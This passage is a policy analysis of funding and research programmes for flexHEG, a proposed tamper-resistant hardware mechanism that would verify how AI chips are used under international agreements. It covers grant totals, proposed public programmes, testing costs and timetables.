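Faster connections take more computing power to encrypt, which limits where the interlock can go. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its own memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own. Encrypting its fast links to neighbouring GPUs would take 3%, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network only 0.5%. This is one reason to put the interlock in the NIC. But the NIC does not carry traffic on the fast links, so the guarantee processor would have to check the work done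 over them by reading the chips' memory, whose contents an owner might fake.

Physical attack is the hardest problem to assess. In early 2025 only four devices on sale had the top rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant security modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they don't know what it would cost per device. Makers of such enclosures tend to keep their methods secret, but flexHEG depends on openness to win foreign trust.

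Foreign governments would also have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. Besides random inspections, each device could use three guarantee processors from different makers that vote on every decision, so that one dishonest maker could not control the result.

The 2024 memo rated the components between technology readiness level (TRL) 2 and TRL 6, and set a target of TRL 7 or above. By April 2025, a prototype monitored a chip's power use, but it was far from the full design. A year later, Ansari still found no working prototype of tamper-resistant metering.

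Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest planned data centres. They estimated that add-on parts could be in use within two to four years if integration were easy. If manufacturers built flexHEG into new chips instead, those chips would replace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturers started work.

### Who has paid

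The largest set of grants with named recipients came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the fund asked for prototypes within 12 months and said it would consider bonuses for faster work. By default, grantees had to publish their designs for anyone to use. The fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper-evident components, which might be easier to defeat if attackers could study them.

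The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million, the non-profit Future of Life Institute $1 million and the donor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The largest recommended grant, $1.2 million, was for the engineering company Amodo Design. Two projects at the company Earendil were to share $1.3 million, and the start-up TamperSec was to get $461,000. Most of the rest was for universities. The fund warned that some grants might fall through, but the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part. The fund's list does not cover what the recipients built.

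In 2024, Tallinn also gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 to work on flexHEG prototypes, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records.

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and manages its own funds, invited proposals for HEMs of all kinds and planned to grant $2 million to $10 million. It preferred designs that could work within one to five years through new firmware or add-on parts. Its four priorities were location checks, offline licensing, limits on how fast data can leave a server (to slow the theft of model weights), and sensors that infer what a chip is doing from signals such as power use. It also wanted to fund enclosures for Nvidia GPUs, attempts to break existing and new security features, and workshops.

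Longview was also considering $2 million to $10 million in seed money for a focused research organisation, a non-profit with full-time engineers and a single technical goal. The organisation would try to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years.

Longview later wrote that it had directed over $50 million across all its causes in 2025 and had helped start the field of HEMs, but it did not say how much went to HEMs. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers potential donors of more than $100,000 a report on the fund's grants.

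Investors have funded related products. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) describes Lucid, a 15-person company that raised $13 million in November 2026. Lucid offers location checks and sells computing that comes with a signed receipt for each job, showing which model ran, on what hardware, and with which policy checks. It has its first commercial contracts, but its method covers only chips that their owners have registered, and it relies on existing TEEs, which have the physical weaknesses described earlier.

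Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the company OPAQUE has published a standard for another function on the flexHEG list. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund round, 2024 | $4.1m | Recommended, though some grants may have fallen through |
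| Tallinn's grant to Saturn Data, 2024 | $0.5m | Listed as a grant |
| Longview's call for proposals, 2025 | $2m to $10m | Planned, with recipients not known |
| Investment in Lucid Computing, 2026 | $13m | Commercial investment, partly for a general computing business |

This count is very incomplete. Only $4.6 million of the philanthropic money has a named recipient, and that figure includes grants that may never have been paid. If Longview spent the full $10 million, the total would be $14.6 million, or more if Longview also funded the research organisation. The count also excludes ARIA's payment for the three reports and any money that other donors may have given without announcing it.

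### How that compares with the cost of a chip

Nvidia reported spending $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or $4.6 million about every three hours and $14.6 million about every ten hours. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that developing Blackwell had cost roughly $10 billion.

Even a much smaller chip project costs more than the known grants. AheadComputing (2026), a start-up that designs CPUs, had raised $53 million and employed nearly 120 people by January 2026, when its first product was still in development. TYLsemi, a start-up that designs custom AI chips, launched with $43 million in early-stage funding, over nine times the named flexHEG grants (Wheatley, 2026).

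However, a flexHEG project would not have to design a whole GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million, and they divide the main research into four projects.

| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12 to 44 |
| Accurate record of a chip's operations | About 24 |
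| Automatic checks of that record | 14 or more |

These add up to 52 to 92 person-years, or a little more. At $250,000 per person a year, salaries would cost $13 million to $23 million. Equipment, test chips and combining the four parts would cost extra. The philanthropic money could therefore pay for several components, but probably not a complete system. Two flexHEG authors have since proposed a $30 million public programme.

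### What donors can and can't buy

Donors are well placed to pay for attacks on existing chips. Baker and colleagues found that chip firms rarely hire leading outside laboratories for this, and a laboratory can buy an H100 without Nvidia's permission. Longview's call covered secure boot, key storage and TEEs, and Longview was especially interested in hardware flaws that no update could fix. The results would help regulators, and also customers who can't judge a chip's security themselves.

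Donors can also pay for prototypes on ordinary hardware. A university can test an enclosure on a GPU it has bought, and programmers can develop the checking software on existing TEEs before anyone makes a guarantee processor. Because grantees generally publish their designs, chip firms can use the results for free.

But a donor can't put new firmware on Nvidia's chips, because secure boot would reject it without Nvidia's signature. Putting a guarantee processor on the chip itself would require even more help from Nvidia, including access to its secret designs. Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC partly because outsiders could build one themselves. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware, though, and would have to agree to replace it, which would be expensive.

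The Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped that prototypes would make chip firms and governments more willing to adopt flexHEG. This seems optimistic, since phone makers did not adopt CHERI even after Arm built a full prototype. Petrie and colleagues accept that someone has to create demand, and suggest doing so through requirements in export rules, data-centre security standards and government purchasing. They based several of these suggestions on an American export framework from January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May.

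### Whether thin funding means a weak idea

FlexHEG may have attracted little money because informed people, including some of its supporters, doubt that it would work. Longview believes that a government willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat any HEM, and it wants to focus on owners who fear getting caught. Yet according to the 2024 memo, it is essential that even highly sophisticated tampering fail. Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find the idea excessive and others to think it would arrive too late, and concede that either group could be right.

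They reply that the research would be useful even if flexHEG never became part of a treaty. Better enclosures would help protect AI models from theft, and a handful of trusted machines could let one country test another's model without seeing its weights. Like O'Gara and colleagues, they argue that the research has to start before the need is certain.

The lack of money is weak evidence that the idea is bad, because even a good governance feature would struggle to attract investors if most of its benefits went to people who don't buy chips. Investors do fund chip security that has customers. IO+'s *Startup Fortaegis raises $50M for chip security* (2026) describes a company that derives secret keys from tiny differences between chips, a technique that flexHEG enclosures might also use. Its $50 million funding round was nearly 11 times the size of the named flexHEG grants. ZeroRISC, which checks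 the integrity of devices from the factory onwards, raised $10 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The grant round is mildly encouraging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to give $1 million to $4 million and gave slightly more than that, and none of its four advisers publicly opposed a grant. But the fund's process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the result is weak evidence of what most experts think.

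The case for public funding is weaker if companies will develop tamper resistance anyway, as Petrie and Aarne expect them to do to protect model weights. They therefore give it a lower priority than tamper evidence. They may be right about protection against thieves and dishonest staff, but a treaty would need protection against a chip owner with a laboratory, which few customers have asked for so far.

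Adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take only two to ten person-years by their estimate, or $0.5 million to $2.5 million in salaries at the same rate. Donors could afford to build a tamper-evident enclosure and pay a good laboratory to attack it. If the laboratory could defeat it cheaply, donors would have a strong reason not to fund the other three projects.

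## What a public research programme for AI chips could look like

Donors could probably pay for several parts of a flexHEG system but not for a complete one. Two detailed proposals would use public money instead. Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) propose a single three-year programme costing about $30 million. In their 2024 CNAS paper on the AI chip supply chain, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri propose spreading the work across several American bodies that already fund chip research. The Trump administration has since closed or stalled some of those bodies.

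### The two proposals

In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple propose that a team of hardware and software specialists build the main parts of flexHEG, including the guarantee processor, the interlock and the enclosure. The team would aim for technology readiness level (TRL) 5 to 6, which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Chip firms would then develop the finished product from open specifications.

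Ammann and Dalrymple suggest running the programme through either DARPA or a focused research organisation. DARPA usually pays several competing teams, so it can try different ideas at once. A focused research organisation puts all the engineers in one non-profit, which should make the work faster. Ammann and Dalrymple advise against separate academic grants because they expect slow, scattered results with little relevance to leading AI chips.

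Proponents of public research funding argue that no company in the industry has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to develop on-chip security alone. They compare AI to the used-car market, which thrived once the odometer let sellers prove a car's mileage. AI developers can't yet prove how they trained a model without giving someone full access to it.

The odometer comparison partly weakens the proposal. Odometers help honest sellers, so car makers had a commercial reason to fit them. If proving how they trained their models would help AI developers win customers, Nvidia should be willing to pay for the technology, as it did with confidential computing. The case for public money is stronger for features that few buyers want, such as a limit on training that a government enforces against the chip's owner.

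The CNAS proposal divides the work among several bodies. DARPA would fund the riskiest early research. The Microelectronics Commons, a Pentagon network of eight regional hubs, would build early prototypes. The National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a research consortium of companies, universities and government, would run a "grand challenge" or smaller programmes on location checks and offline licensing. It would also support promising designs until industry could adopt them. NIST would coordinate funders and improve security standards. A separate federal programme on chip packaging could develop the enclosures.

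This plan would use existing staff and budgets, but no single body would be responsible for making the parts work together. Ammann and Dalrymple see this weakness in scattered grants.

### Should chip firms do the work?

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri think that Nvidia, Intel and AMD are "uniquely positioned" to do this research because they have the knowledge, staff and core technology. Public research would complement the companies' work by taking on high-risk projects and using the intelligence agencies' experience of hardware attacks. Their view of the companies seems to contradict that of Ammann and Dalrymple, who think no company is well placed.

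Nvidia clearly has the skills and resources to build features that mainly serve governments, but it has lacked a reason to, as its slow move to location checks showed. At its reported rate, it spends $30 million on research about every 20 hours, so a grant of that size would hardly change its plans and might pay for work it would have done anyway. A secret Nvidia design would also do little to reassure a foreign government that had to rely on it.

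It therefore makes sense for chip firms to pay for the protection their customers want and to handle the firmware and silicon that only they can change. A public programme can attack existing chips, publish the results, and develop open designs for enclosures and guarantee processors. Nvidia would still have to cooperate for these designs to be built into its chips, and easier export licences could give it a reason to do so.

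### What happened to the American bodies

The non-profit Natcast ran the NSTC under a $7.4 billion federal award. The Commerce Department cancelled the award in August 2025, after the Justice Department advised that the government had broken the law by creating a corporation to act as an agency without specific permission from Congress. Commerce put NIST in charge of the NSTC, and Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that the change led to the loss of at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million in administrative costs. It also reports that Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of awards out of $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research.

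NIST now invites companies to apply for CHIPS R&D funding through one broad call for proposals. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that NIST staff described a "venture capital-style approach". Applicants should request at least $10 million and suggest how taxpayers could earn a financial return. Two former Commerce officials expected the department to fund product development in exchange for shares, leaving less money for high-risk, exploratory research.

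In April 2026 Commerce published a charter under which it will run the NSTC itself. By May it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation about the centre, although the law requires all three to take part. GAO found no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to write one.

| Body | Role in the CNAS proposal | Situation in 2026 |
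|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Early, high-risk research | Active in AI security |
| NSTC | Main HEM programme | Commerce is restarting it without a detailed plan |
| Packaging programme | Tamper-proof enclosures | One $100m award terminated, two others in doubt |
| Microelectronics Commons | Early prototypes | Active, with more than $200m in second-year awards |
| NIST | Coordination and standards | Active, and now also runs the call for proposals |

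The Microelectronics Commons is in the best condition. NSTXL's *Microelectronics Commons Project Year 2 Awards Announced* (2026) reports that 26 projects received second-year funding, after first-year awards of $270 million. Manufacturing Dive reports that in April the Pentagon invited proposals for a third year.

Chip security could still qualify for NSTC money. The law lists four research areas for the centre, including measurement for security and supply chain verification, and NIST's call accepts projects in all four. Research on how much it costs to break into an AI chip would fit that description. But a team that gives its designs away can offer little financial return, so the new approach is a poor fit for an open programme.

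### What public funders support now

Governments already spend sums of this size on related problems. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million of chip research. In the project closest to on-chip security, OBSIDIA Semiconductors would receive up to $34 million to develop ways to detect counterfeit and malicious components. That could help inspectors check that a guarantee processor matched its published design, but it would not stop the processor's owner from attacking it.

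Most of the other awards are for faster chips, new materials or quantum computing. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips* describes an October round that included two fusion energy companies. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) reports a November award of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company.

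DARPA accepts the underinvestment argument for AI software. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint programme with the National Science Foundation and a NIST centre for AI standards, and argues that some national security problems remain "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's 15 research challenges are about understanding AI models, controlling them and defending them against attack, and none is about chips. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge, somewhat more than the hardware programme would cost.

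The closest existing project is GUARD, part of the Microelectronics Commons. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) lists it at $4.8 million. The arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman leads a team that connects a separate security component to a commercial Nvidia GPU. The component checks that conditions are safe before it lets the GPU process critical information. The team expects to raise the technology from TRL 2 or 3 to TRL 5. In May 2026, MMEC (2026), the Ohio hub that supports GUARD, included a GPU project, probably GUARD, among its second-year awards.

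GUARD is meant to protect the armed forces' equipment if an enemy captures it. A flexHEG system would have to withstand attacks by the chip's owner, who has much more time and can practise on other chips. But both need a small trusted component that can stop a GPU from running, so a public programme could build on GUARD's results if the Pentagon shared them.

British funders have come closer to the subject than most, since ARIA helped pay for the flexHEG reports. ARIA's newer Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust*. The programme mainly funds work on AI agents that need to negotiate with and check one another, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) also offers money for "new cyber-physical trust primitives", meaning basic tools that connect digital security to physical devices. Grants range from £100,000 to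 £3 million per team, which could pay for an enclosure or part of a guarantee processor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and is not a chip programme.

Two other UK government initiatives could lead to more work on chips. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) aims to strengthen the country's position in AI hardware. The call for information *Secure AI infrastructure* invites responses from AI chip makers and from specialists in confidential computing and verification.

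### Firmware, enclosure or new silicon

Firmware is the quickest place to start, but Nvidia would have to sign any new firmware, and the company already has its own location check. Public money would do more good if it were spent on testing Nvidia's firmware than on writing a rival version.

New silicon could give the best protection, but it depends on the chip firms. An enclosure with a separate guarantee processor is the better choice for a public programme, because outsiders can build both and this is the clearest gap in research.

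The processor could later move closer to the GPU as a chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with larger ones. Idaho Scientific is developing a secure processor of this kind in a three-year project that the Department of Defense lists at $7.8 million. To save work, the company is licensing an existing processor design from Synopsys and adding its own memory protection. An open programme could not publish Synopsys's design, so it might need an alternative, such as one of the open RISC-V designs.

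Even an add-on will be hard to develop without access to other companies' designs, because the guarantee processor has to understand the data that passes through the interlock, and chip firms publish little about how their systems work. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes a British laboratory, with £70 million of public funding, that addresses a similar problem for start-ups. They have no open platform on which to demonstrate AI hardware, because large closed systems dominate the market, so the laboratory builds complete racks for them to use. A flexHEG team could test its interlock there without Nvidia's permission, but would then have to repeat the work on Nvidia's hardware, because most of the chips that governments want to verify are Nvidia's.

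### Open or classified, and who should run it

DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) is an example of a classified programme. In March, DARPA invited proposals for 36 months of research on cyber security, AI models and AI hardware, but it has not said publicly what the hardware work involves. The programme is top secret with special access restrictions, and foreign organisations and individuals cannot take part. Participants have three months to set up their security before the research starts.

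Secrecy is reasonable for research on attacking chips already in use, but it would be a serious mistake for a feature that foreign buyers or treaty partners have to trust, as the Clipper chip showed. Ammann and Dalrymple want the whole design to be open so that outsiders can look for flaws and hidden functions.

An open programme could still let intelligence agencies attack its prototypes in private, which would give it some of the expertise that CNAS wants to use. But an agency that found a flaw might keep it secret to exploit later, so the programme would also need attackers who publish their results, including some from countries that might rely on the design.

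The end of Natcast affects what kind of organisation should do the research. The Justice Department objected that Commerce had itself created a corporation that acted as an agency. A focused research organisation founded by donors and working under an ordinary government contract would probably avoid this problem. Congress could also explicitly authorise a new body. Either would be safer than repeating an arrangement that a later administration could declare void.

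The new body should probably be temporary, so it should have a fixed end date and publish everything before it closes. Natcast's founders took inspiration from imec, a Belgian chip research centre that began in 1984 with only government money and, according to Zhang, got 75% of its budget from industry by 2024. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, from rebuilding.tech, attributes part of imec's success to steady public funding in its first decade, which kept it from becoming a research service for established firms. But imec develops manufacturing methods that chip companies want, whereas a centre for governance features might never find enough paying members.

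The programme could fund its main design under a contract, because a team that has to build a complete system needs steady pay. It could also offer large prizes to anyone who defeats the design. Prizes suit this work very well because it is easy to verify that a laboratory has broken an enclosure.

### Testing, standards and reasons to stop

The people who attack a prototype should not work for the team that built it. ARIA separates these roles in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds secure systems, and £2 million to £3 million for a separate team that attacks them. DARPA's bug bounty found flaws that the developers of its secure processors had missed, but the bounty's researchers worked remotely. Physical attacks cost more because they often destroy the chip. Breaking 100 GPUs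 at $30,000 each would cost $3 million in hardware alone.

The programme should measure the cost of repeating an attack as well as the cost of the first success. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million working out how to extract a chip's private key, and then needs $500 for each further chip. The average cost is

cost per chip = $2,000,000 ÷ number of chips + $500

For ten chips, this comes to $200,500 each. For 10,000 chips, it comes to $700 each, about 2% of the price of a $30,000 GPU. An enclosure like this would stop a small smuggler but not a government with a large stock of chips.

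NIST's FIPS 140-3 standard would give the results a common scale. It defines four increasing levels of security for secure processors, with requirements for physical protection, firmware and resistance to leaks through signals such as power use. CNAS wants NIST to identify where existing standards fall short for HEMs. A rating would help buyers who can't judge security themselves, and a regulator could require a particular level. But Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, so the programme should publish its estimates of what an attack would cost alongside any rating.

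A design can also fail by giving too many false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 enclosed chips would have almost three a day. Owners would not accept this if an alarm erased the keys or destroyed the chip. For the cluster to have fewer than one a month, each enclosure would have to average more than 800 years between false alarms.

The programme needs clear criteria for stopping, because officials and researchers will find it hard to abandon a project they have started. According to rebuilding.tech, research on public-private partnerships suggests that successful ones "ruthlessly prune projects" without punishing managers for taking risks. A first phase of 18 months could cost $8 million and pay for a tamper-evident enclosure, attacks on existing chips and an early guarantee processor. The government would pay the remaining $22 million only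 if the enclosure kept a GPU cool at full power, rarely gave false alarms and was expensive to defeat repeatedly. If the enclosure had a 50% chance of passing these tests, the programme's expected cost would be $19 million.

### AI-written proofs

Part of the cost comes from making sure that the guarantee processor's software has no flaws. A formal proof can show that a program has a particular property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary tests only try some inputs. Such proofs have traditionally been expensive. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that would cost $5 million, a sixth of the proposed budget.

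AI could make this much cheaper. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems.

FlexHEG would benefit more than most chip projects from proofs that take less work to write, because its guarantee processor is meant to be simple and open. A foreign government could run the proof checker itself, without trusting the people or the AI that wrote the proof. It would still have to confirm that the proof covered the right properties. For example, a proof might rule out memory errors only for inputs up to a set size, which is much narrower than proving that a chip will always enforce its rules.

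A proof also can't show that drilling into the enclosure will trigger its sensors, or that a factory made the chip according to the design. The savings should therefore come mostly from work on the guarantee processor's firmware and the software that checks its records. The programme could spend the savings on more tests of physical attacks.

### Whether $30 million is enough

Petrie and Aarne's labour estimates give a rough budget. At $250,000 per person-year, $30 million would cover their four research projects and leave some money for everything else.

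| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Guarantee processor | $3.0m | $11.0m |
| Record of a chip's operations | $6.0m | $6.0m |
| Automatic checks of that record | $3.5m | $3.5m |
| Left for equipment, test chips, outside attacks and combining the parts | $17.0m | $7.0m |
| Total | $30.0m | $30.0m |

The budget is comfortable under the low estimate. Under the high estimate, $7 million would remain, and $3 million for GPUs and a similar sum for an attack team would use up most of it, leaving little room for delays.

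Ammann and Dalrymple give a figure of $30 million for both ways of running the programme, but that amount suits a single organisation much better. If DARPA divided it among three competing teams, each would get $10 million, which is less than the $13 million needed for salaries even in the low estimate. Three teams that each built the whole system would need $60 million to $90 million in total. DARPA could still hold a competition for one part, such as the enclosure.

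Earlier programmes also suggest that $30 million is the lower end of a realistic range. DARPA's SSITH programme cost about $60 million over three years and did not address physical attacks. Arm's Morello processor received £37.5 million of public money and roughly £100 million from Arm, but Arm was building a complete high-performance chip, whereas a flexHEG team would add its parts to an existing GPU.

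The Microelectronics Commons gives a very rough estimate of the cost of raising a technology by one readiness level. Site Selection's *Chipping Away* reports that its projects had achieved 14 such increases by March 2026, after about $270 million in first-year awards. That is about $19 million per level, although many projects were still at an early stage. GUARD expected to gain two or three levels for $4.8 million, or about $2 million each. Its final cost will probably be higher, because the $4.8 million figure predates the second-year awards.

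### A possible timetable, and the risk of arriving too late

The table assumes that the programme starts in July 2027 and meets its three-year target. The dates after that depend on how long the chip firms take, so the later rows are only illustrations.

| Date | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | First results from attacks on existing chips | Six months of testing |
| January 2029 | Decision to continue or stop | End of an 18-month first phase |
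| July 2030 | Working prototype at TRL 5 to 6 | Ammann and Dalrymple's target |
| July 2031 to July 2033 | Add-on processors and enclosures in use | One to three more years |
| March 2034 to mid-2038 | New chips with built-in protection replace older ones in leading AI development | Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from July 2030 |

This schedule would fit the Chip Security Act fairly well if Congress passed it in December 2026. The first attack results would be ready before the Commerce Department's assessment of stronger mechanisms in December 2028. The prototype would arrive about five months before the deadline for the optional rule that could follow. Officials would then know whether the technology worked before deciding whether to require it.

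A faster schedule may be possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought a team could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they warned that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research.

Even the faster schedule may be too slow. Petrie and Aarne's target of 2027 for large-scale use already looks unachievable. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that data centres built over the next few years will contain most future AI hardware. If they are right, a prototype in 2030 would come too late for most of that hardware.

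A late start would matter less if total computing power grew quickly. If it doubled every year, chips installed before the new protection arrived would provide at most a quarter of the total two years later. If it doubled every two and a half years, reaching that point would take five years. But a government could still use the older chips to cheat on a treaty, so the treaty would need some way to account for them.

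Governments that needed an agreement before 2030 could rely mainly on human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, provided countries let them in. Tamper-evident enclosures would make those visits more useful. A funder who expected the most dangerous period to come before 2030 should therefore fund enclosures, attacks on existing firmware and tools for inspectors, and leave the guarantee processor for later.
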